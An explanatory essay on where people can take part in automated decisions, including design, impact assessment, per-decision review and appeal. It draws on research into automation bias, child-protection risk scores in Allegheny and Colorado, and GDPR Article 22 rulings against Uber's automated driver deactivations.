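# Human involvement in automated decision-making beyond review of each decision

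## Where people can take part in an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes through a score, ranking or recommendation. Welfare agencies use such software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, lenders to approve credit, employers to sort applicants, and hospitals to support diagnosis. The software may use machine learning or just a short list of fixed rules. A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved before the output takes effect. To avoid solely automated decisions, legislators most often choose per-decision review, in which a person checks each output before it takes effect and can change it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in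 them.

People can take part at several stages of an automated decision, including the check just before it takes effect. Crootof and her colleagues, all law professors, point out that people also choose a system's design, select its data, frame the question it answers and evaluate the results afterwards. Lawmakers who concentrate on the single decision overlook these other stages.

### One claim, from design to appeal

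Nadia, an invented claimant, is a cleaner who receives housing benefit from her city. To find claimants who hide income, the city buys software that compares the income each person declares with payroll records and scores the claim from 0 to 100. If the score is 70 or above, the software recommends stopping the benefit. Nadia's employer runs short of cash and pays her March wages in April, together with her April wages. The payroll record for April shows twice the income she declared for that month, and her claim scores 82.

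People could have acted on this problem well before April. Design-stage participation means that affected people, their representatives or front-line staff influence what a system does before anyone uses it. In Nadia's city, the participants might be a tenants' group, a few claimants and the caseworkers who handle housing benefit. They can change more than anyone who comes later, including which records the software reads, how it assigns wages to months, where the threshold sits and whether the city buys the software at all. A caseworker who has dealt with late wages before would tell the designers to count pay in the month when the person earned it. But these participants see only a specification and perhaps some test results, so they have to imagine cases like Nadia's.

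People who take part in an automated decision need somebody to act on what they say. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

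An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely effects on people, written before the system is used and updated later. The agency's own staff usually write it, sometimes with outside reviewers. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, trace these assessments to a 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, modelled on environmental assessment. The assessors describe the system's purpose and data, the harms it could do to different groups, the results of fairness tests, and the arrangements for monitoring and redress. They look at effects across groups, while a caseworker looks at individual files. In Nadia's city they might discover that the software flags hourly-paid workers three times as often as salaried ones, and they could then delay the launch or make the city raise the threshold. According to Darapaneni and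 colleagues, assessments most often fall short by becoming a checklist that the organisation rarely returns to.

Per-decision review happens when the software proposes to stop Nadia's benefit. An officer opens her file and sees the score, the declared income and the payroll figure. The officer can approve the stop or override it, and she could also ring Nadia. Her power covers only this claim, and whether she really has it depends on her working conditions. Meaningful human involvement requires a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. Nadia's officer has sixty files to clear by five o'clock, and she approves the stop. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues that also requires the reviewer to be in command of herself, and so not exhausted, and to want to do the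 job properly. The EDPS adds that reviewers may hesitate to override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

When a letter tells Nadia that her benefit has ended, she can bring an individual appeal, a request by the affected person that somebody reconsider a decision already made. If the law entitles her to an appeal, she has a right to contest. She takes part for the first time since she filed her claim, and she brings two payslips and a note from her employer, which nobody else had. A second officer or a tribunal sees more of her circumstances than anyone before, and can restore the benefit and pay the arrears. By then she may have missed a month's rent. The original decisions still stand for other claimants with the same employer who do not appeal.

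### Errors that happen once and errors that repeat

If a clerk had typed Nadia's declared income as 1,200 when she wrote 2,100, that would be a one-off error. It affects one person, and an attentive reviewer or an appeal can fully correct it. The late-wages problem is a systemic error. The system's rule produces it, so it recurs in the claim of everyone whose employer pays late. Faulty data or a badly set threshold can also cause systemic errors. If the officer had overridden the stop, Nadia would have kept her benefit, but the rule would have continued to affect other people whose files were with other officers.

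Appeals have the same limitation. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that algorithmic harm usually consists of losses that are small for each person but large in total, which individual grievance procedures handle worst. The remedy is to connect individual cases to the people who control the rule. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS recommends that EU institutions record and analyse every override, look for the root cause after a failure, and use reports from affected people when updating the system. It also recommends giving reviewers "stop-the-line" authority, which lets anyone reviewing decisions who suspects a systemic problem halt the whole system without risking reprisal. The EDPS considers a system's design deficient if it requires frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and says the institution should not use such a system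 until it has dealt with the risks.

Nadia is also a false positive, a case that the system flags even though what it looks for is absent. False positives trade off against missed cases. Imagine that 10,000 people claim housing benefit in the city and 200 of them hide income. At a threshold of 70, the software flags 600 claims and catches 150 of the 200, which leaves 450 false positives. If the city lowered the threshold to 60, it might catch 180 but flag 1,400 claims, 1,220 of them honest. Crootof and colleagues describe the same trade-off in skin-cancer screening, where a tool that catches more cancers will typically mislabel more harmless lesions. People decide who bears the mistakes when they set the threshold at the design stage, whether or not they realize it.

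Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without human involvement, the software flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and, when no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The difference suggests that review helps, even though it left many false accusations in place, but the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest to begin with. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

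One reason reviewers miss such errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. Darapaneni and colleagues cite older work by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. The effect is strongest in high-volume work such as benefit administration. To counter this bias, a manager can require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's score, ask them for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with it, and audit a sample of the cases where they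 agreed.

Asking people to look harder at every case has drawbacks. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many began by checking every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and check those answers, or to concentrate on borderline marks. These are impressions from four workshops on interface design.

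### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a person's position in an automated system with the metaphor of a loop, which comes from control engineering, as *Humanwashing* (2026) recounts. In a control loop, a sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator acts on the difference. If the designer adds a person to that circuit, the person is "in the loop". In later usage, a person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the aims and reviews the totals. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI use similar terms, with "human-in-command" as the most distant position. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people watching a system become less attentive over time,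 and totals reveal harm to individuals late.

The terms alone tell a reader little about who controls what, as *Humanwashing* argues. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which is whether the system can produce its decision without the person. If it cannot, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If it can, and the person can prevent or change the result, the person is a switch and is on the loop. In Nadia's city, a single setting could determine which role the officer has. On a day when the officer is ill, Nadia keeps her benefit if the stop needs the officer's approval, but loses it if the stop takes effect at midnight unless the officer objects.

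*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. Baum and Laux show that only a person who can act before an output takes effect can change that decision. Someone who reads the logs every month, or who sets limits in advance, changes future decisions. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because it is the last chance to prevent the harm. That is right for a single error such as a mistyped income, but when the rule itself mishandles late wages, the person who reads the monthly totals and rewrites the rule does far more good than the officer at the gate.

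Individual appeal fits none of the three positions well, because it reopens a single decision after it has been made, and how long after depends on the procedure. Baum and Laux's test is whether a person can intervene before the output becomes effective, however long that takes. An appeal that keeps Nadia's benefit running until someone has heard her would therefore serve much the same purpose as per-decision review, with the advantage that she takes part.

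### What the human is wanted for

Crootof and colleagues point out that policymakers who put a person into a system seldom state what the person is there to do, so nobody can tell whether the arrangement works. They set out nine roles that a human might fill. Four purposes matter most for a claim like Nadia's.

A person's simplest role is to catch errors, such as a mistyped income. Crootof and colleagues include correcting bias in the same role, but an officer reviewing one file can hardly tell that the software flags hourly-paid workers too often. She would need the group figures in an impact assessment to see that.

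A person can also hear about circumstances that the data omit. *Humans in the Loop* gives the example of a medical tool that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption holds for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient will adjust for that. The EDPS gives similar examples from welfare, where records conflict with declared income or a claimant has no documents to show hardship. It argues that the software itself should recognise such cases and pass them to a person. A phone call would have settled Nadia's claim, which is a case of this kind.

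The third purpose is respect for the person. Some lawyers, especially in Europe, hold that a machine's decision on a serious matter reduces someone to a "data shadow", and that the person is owed a human decision-maker whatever the outcome. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human matters because she listens, gives reasons and lets the person answer back. An officer whom Nadia never meets might be enough under the strong version, but under the weaker one Nadia needs a hearing, or at least a reply to what she wrote. However, a human presence may make a decision look more legitimate even when the explanation given has little to do with how the system reached its result.

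Somebody should also take responsibility for the decision. It is fair to hold a person responsible when she had the power, information, judgment and time to decide, but often she did not. Elish and Hwang call a person in that position a "liability sponge", and Elish elsewhere uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Nadia's officer, with her sixty files, would take the blame for a payroll rule that she did not write and could not change, while the people who chose it went unnoticed. A person may also be there to slow a system down, to take over when it breaks, or to preserve a job. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins, present to show that something has been done.

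### The legal origin

French legislators worried about responsibility for automated decisions before the systems that make them were common. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal 2020) traces France's 1978 data protection law to a scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link its records on citizens through a single identifier. The parliamentary report on the bill warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The law forbade courts to base any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile, and forbade public authorities and private bodies to use one as their sole basis. The European directive of 1995 extended a softer rule, with exceptions, to every member state. During the drafting, in 1992, the European Commission had observed that a machine's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too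 much weight, a problem now called automation bias. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives people a right to contest many of those it allows.

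## Officials reviewing risk scores in courts and child protection

Laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR assume that a person who checks an automated decision will notice when the software is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares that assumption with research on how people use such software. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. By oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm gives its output, which is per-decision review. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the output, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement.

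Green concludes that people cannot do what these policies require of them. An agency can satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions by having a reviewer approve everything, and the restriction has no effect in court, where a judge already makes the decision. Discretion helps only if officials override the algorithm in the right cases, but in most of the studies Green reviews, people reject good advice and follow bad advice. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. The documents that call for meaningful involvement do not define it, though they suggest that reviewers should understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions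 to check.

Bad overrides can leave people worse off than no overrides. Suppose the software in Nadia's city decides 90 of every 100 claims correctly, and an officer overrides ten of the 100 at random. On average she corrects one mistake and makes nine new ones, so wrong decisions rise from 10 to 18. To improve on the software, she has to be right in more than half of the cases she changes. Green thinks this is a lot to expect, because agencies buy software that predicts better than their staff and then tell those staff to check it. His argument is strongest when the official and the software have the same information. An officer who predicts worse than the software on average can still be right about Nadia's claim if she has phoned Nadia and heard about the late wages.

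Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing defendants. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, so it required warnings to accompany it and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some sentences. He argues that if the court distrusted COMPAS, it should not have let judges use it.

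Reviewers can also take the blame for a system's errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly false. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that review would shift responsibility in this way even if it caught errors reliably. He would rather have agencies justify a system publicly before adopting it.

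### Judges who override the score

Much of the evidence behind Green's pessimism comes from American courts. Before a trial, a judge decides whether the defendant waits at home or in jail, and in many places software predicts how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises studies which found that these scores either did not reduce the number of people in jail or reduced it much less than reformers had hoped, largely because judges varied so widely in how far they followed the recommendations. When judges departed from a recommendation to release, they put more people in jail.

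In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that the gap between the rates at which judges jailed Black and white defendants grew after the judges began to receive risk scores. De-Arteaga and her colleagues report that the gap grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

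Differences in release rates between counties can widen the racial gap in detention even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, if judges release nine out of ten low-risk defendants in a mostly white county but six out of ten in a county with many Black residents, low-risk Black defendants across the state will go to jail more often than low-risk white ones. Reviewing cases one at a time would not reveal the cause.

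Green and his co-author Chen ran experiments on how people use risk scores. Green reports that the scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but that participants could not tell good predictions from bad ones, typically departed from the score at the wrong times, and showed racial bias in how they used it. In a later experiment on simulated pretrial decisions, Green and Chen found that a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to the other things a judge has to consider, without realising it. Even a correct score can therefore change what a reviewer is trying to achieve, which is a separate problem from failing to spot a wrong score.

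These experiments probably understate what an experienced official can add, because participants in a simulated case know only what the researchers put in the file, whereas a judge can question the defendant. Even so, real judges have made poor overrides. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe a continuing pattern of poor overrides in research up to 2023, though they also cite studies in which experts partly corrected an algorithm's bias. There is still little randomised evidence from courts, and the field experiment they mention, by Imai and colleagues, covered only one judge.

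### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

Green acknowledges an exception, the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave its workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models use county records, including those on benefits, earlier reports and criminal justice, to estimate how likely the county is to remove a child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

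Some time after the launch, it emerged that the screen had been showing wrong scores in some cases because database queries were returning zeros for information that the county did hold. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues obtained the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen and with what the workers did. After they excluded families with open investigations and calls that the county must investigate by law, their data from January 2015 to December 2017 contained 11,802 referrals. Researchers could not ethically run this as an experiment, since they would have to show staff false scores about children who might be in danger.

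The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but their choices moved closer to the scores. Among cases that belonged in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not follow wrong scores blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The county later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate a case that belonged in the mandatory range as when the screen showed the label correctly.

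The workers did less well with scores that were too high, which is the error that matters most to someone in Nadia's position. They investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the top of the scale, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit for other reasons, so the investigations in that 57% were not necessarily all mistakes.

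The way the hotline worked probably explains the good result. The call workers heard the allegation, which the models did not use, and they could open the same county records that the faulty queries had misread. They had made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to read a file. A worker who read the file and paid little attention to the score would also have produced the pattern that De-Arteaga and her colleagues found, so the data cannot show that anyone recognised a particular score as false. The workers made up for the systemic error in individual cases, but the error continued. The researchers suggest that staff might have discovered it if the screen had displayed the inputs behind each score, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the records.

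### What reviewers did to the racial gap

A second group of researchers, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, asked whether the Allegheny workers made the tool's decisions more equal between Black and white children. In 2022 they published a comparison of the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then told them that their data contained errors, such as an identifier that could refer to more than one child, and sent a corrected file. They reran the whole analysis and published the old and new figures side by side in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues 2022). The corrected figures cover cases in which staff had a choice.

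| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff who used the tool produced a far smaller gap than the tool would have produced by itself. The first version of the analysis found the same pattern, with a gap of 9 points for staff and 20 for the tool alone, and the result survived the correction. The table also shows that the gap was almost the same as before the tool was introduced, so the workers prevented the tool from widening the existing gap.

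The size of their contribution depends on what one assumes the tool would have done alone. The calculation assumes that the county would have investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. Those children were 58% of all children in the data, well above the share that staff investigated, and De-Arteaga and her colleagues think the county already investigated as many families as it could. A higher threshold would have selected fewer children of both races, and the gap might have been larger or smaller.

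The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff who used it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the new data, staff who used the tool were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate, and they doubt that accuracy is the right measure. The tool predicts removal from home, while workers consider other questions about the family, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

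Some critics object to the records used to train the Allegheny tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports the argument that agencies over-surveil some families and make arbitrary decisions about them, and that the tool learns these biases.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny researchers had to reconstruct what would have happened under other conditions, whereas Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Small teams met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They heard each report read aloud in full, and then, for about half of the households, chosen at random, they could look up a score. They saw no score for the other households. The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. It was based on the family's past contact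 with child protection and took no account of the new allegation. The trial covered 4,681 children, and Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to see how they fared.

Children whose teams had access to the score came to less harm. Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this estimate falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six signs of possible maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The number of children with extremely poor results on this index fell by 60%, but the researchers had not preregistered that analysis.

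The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, without investigating more families or sending more investigators to children with high scores. Children whose cases they closed went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits than equivalent children in the control group, and investigators found injuries more often in the families they did visit. According to the meeting notes, teams that could see the score talked more about who had custody and what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a long history and left them more time for the present allegation. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

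This is the best field evidence that officials and a risk score can work well together, but it measures what a score adds to officials' decisions. Judging whether to require review of each decision means comparing software alone with software and a reviewer. State law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for a group of families, so Grimon and Mills calculated what would have happened if it had. On assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children did slightly better when people decided with the score than when the algorithm decided alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff selected without it.

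The Colorado score may also have corrected a racial bias among staff. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, this difference almost disappeared. But only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black, and the smallest groups in this comparison had around two dozen children, so the exact figure is unreliable. Grimon and Mills cite two before-and-after evaluations of similar tools that also found smaller racial disparities once staff had a score, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince in 2019 and by Rittenhouse and colleagues in 2024. However, the corrected Allegheny figures show almost no change.

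### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Child-protection workers had information that their software lacked. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers without that advantage. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models to predict who would be a good worker or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models excluded both characteristics.

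Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs of these applicants. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair system and a third had advice from the generic one. Gaudeul and her colleagues told the last group that the system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

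The warning made no detectable difference: participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Neither system had much influence on any single choice. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Over thousands of choices, however, these small effects added up. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the generic system. The generic system also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair one did not remove the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it.

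The pay may help explain why nobody resisted. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and most would have maximized their earnings by following whichever system they had, including the discriminatory one. This made it hard for them to act on conscience, though perhaps realistically so. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override the system and a way to find out whether their decisions had been right.

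The Commission's summary in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions as a whole instead of depending on individual overseers. This is consistent with a University of Washington laboratory experiment, reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, in which people who made hiring decisions with a biased AI system reproduced its bias. The bias fell by 13% when they first took a test designed to reveal their own unconscious associations, a modest gain for a measure aimed only at the reviewer.

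### Reviewers of language-model output

Most of this research concerns numerical scores, such as the Colorado score, which came from a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Officials now also have to check text and judgments from language models, and there is much less evidence about how well they do this. In one example, Faas and colleagues held workshops where they asked experts to check the marks that a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had given to student tests. Participants wanted to know exactly what their job was, to contribute something of their own and to discuss cases with colleagues. However, the workshops don't show what share of wrong marks a reviewer catches.

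De-Arteaga and her colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's advice, in tasks with a right answer that a person could in principle discover, such as a diagnosis. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people discard a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. It appears mainly in forecasts of what someone will do. Checking a mark or a summary of a file is more like a diagnosis, so over-reliance is probably the greater danger. A language model can also give fluent reasons for its answer. These could make a reviewer's work harder if explanations lead people to trust wrong recommendations, as several studies that Green cites found.

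Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) note in *Crediting Humans* that little is known about what human reviewers do in practice, even for credit decisions, where automated scoring is common.

### When reviewers catch errors

The most important difference between these cases is what the reviewer knows. Allegheny's call workers had the caller's account and could read the original records. Colorado's designers deliberately kept the score narrow, and staff knew it summarised only the past, so they knew which part of the judgment was left to them. Grimon and Mills connect this with a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people and algorithms work best together when the person is better at some part of the task and knows which part. The recruiters and lenders in the European experiment saw the same few facts as the software. They told interviewers their strength was judging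 an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, but the experiment gave them little chance to do so.

The authority to override a system also matters, but it is not enough on its own. Allegheny's workers closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though each closure required a supervisor's approval. Judges can depart from a score without anyone's approval, and their overrides have often made matters worse. The professionals in the European experiment could choose any applicant but still deferred to what they thought their employer wanted.

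A reviewer also needs time to use what she knows. Complex tasks and time pressure both increase automation bias, according to the studies De-Arteaga and her colleagues review. The call workers had time to inspect the records behind a score, and the Colorado teams spent 15 minutes or more on about a quarter of their cases. Nadia's officer, with sixty files, could not have done this. The order of work may also help. The Colorado teams heard the full report before they saw the score, so they had already begun to form a view of the family.

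Agencies find feedback the hardest condition to provide. People rely less on an algorithm after they have watched it repeat a mistake, but many reviewers never learn which outputs were mistaken. The feedback they do get is lopsided. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge will probably hear about it, but nobody can show that a person in jail would have come back for trial. Judges who learn only from the first kind of mistake have a reason to override the algorithm in favour of detention, which may partly explain why American judges so often do. Child protection agencies learn a good deal about the families they investigate but little about those they leave alone. Grimon and Mills could fill that gap only because they had hospital records that the staff never saw.

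The Allegheny result also depended on skills that the workers had acquired before the score existed. De-Arteaga and her colleagues ask whether later hotline hires, who have never had to decide without a score, would notice the same errors. Their data end 17 months after the launch, which is too early to tell.

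## Uber's driver deactivations and what counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a reviewer can affect whether it applies even if they never catch a mistake. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide whether a particular reviewer's involvement was meaningful. Some of their clearest answers come from cases about the ride-hailing company Uber, whose software cut drivers off from their work.

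According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low permanently lost their accounts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's regulators work together, summarizes the authority's account in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of what Uber's systems treated as suspected fraud: taking a needless detour to raise the fare and accepting a trip without meaning to complete it.

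The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority took over because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

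In August 2026 the Dutch regulator announced a third fine against Uber, of €824,990,000, for making solely automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts this at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Only one fine under the GDPR has been larger, and it concerned data transfers. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at the deactivations first.

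Sterling reports that Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, that a person reviewed these cases before any account was closed for good, and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. As evidence that the practice affected few people, Uber says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published its own count. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed. In October 2026, the EDPB reported that there was no final court decision yet.

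Disputing a suspension is an individual appeal, which may get a driver back to work sooner, but by then the driver has already lost fares, and no person took part in the original decision. The Dutch authority found what the CNIL calls a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations it penalised, so it did not need to judge how good Uber's reviewers were.

### When Article 22 applies

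Article 22(1) applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contract, as when an agency refuses a benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples, which Rijo quotes: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

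Uber's permanent deactivations easily meet this condition, since they end both the driver's contract and the income from it. Temporary suspensions are more debatable. The Dutch authority counted them because a suspended driver earns nothing through Uber. Uber's argument that most were brief could have some force on appeal, since losing an hour's work is much less serious than being refused a mortgage. However, a suspension of even three days may leave a driver unable to pay rent on time.

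In guidelines issued in 2017, European regulators, through a group then called the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition. On this reading, a company breaks the law by making a decision the article covers, even if nobody objects. The European Commission later tried to change this reading. The difference matters to people in the drivers' position because, if Article 22 only gave them a right to object, they would first have to find out that software had made the decision, and Uber had not told its drivers enough about that.

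The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. It may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

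A platform with thousands of drivers might argue that it needs automatic suspensions to carry out its contracts, because a dishonest driver can overcharge many passengers before an employee reviews the case. The argument is stronger for a short suspension than for permanent removal over low ratings, because ratings build up slowly and the company has time to have someone review them.

Drivers are now trying to extend Article 22 to much smaller decisions. In the collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (2026), a foundation argues that Uber breaks the prohibition when its software sets the driver's pay for each trip and chooses which driver gets it. One badly paid trip matters much less than a lost account, but together these decisions determine what a driver earns. Passengers would not wait long enough for a person to check each one. The foundation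 also argues that none of the exceptions applies, so if its whole claim succeeds, Uber will have to change how it assigns and prices trips.

### The reviewers in Kraków

In another group of cases, Uber did have reviewers. Uber had told four drivers by message that they had lost their accounts because of fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that software alone had made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber replied that a program called ERAF first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two employees on a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its protocols required those employees to consider facts besides the software's findings.

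The lower court did not accept that the suspensions were made without human input, according to Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that Uber's risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding what to do.

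The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

Since Uber described the same two-stage procedure for all the drivers, the written protocol cannot explain why the results differed. The court looked at what Uber's staff had done in each case and sensibly expected Uber to provide the evidence, because a driver cannot know what happened in an office in Kraków. Looking for an interview also made sense. As on the Allegheny hotline, hearing from someone can bring in facts that the software lacks, such as a road closure. But an interview shows only that somebody listened. The interviewer may have had no real power to keep the account open, or may have already decided to close it.

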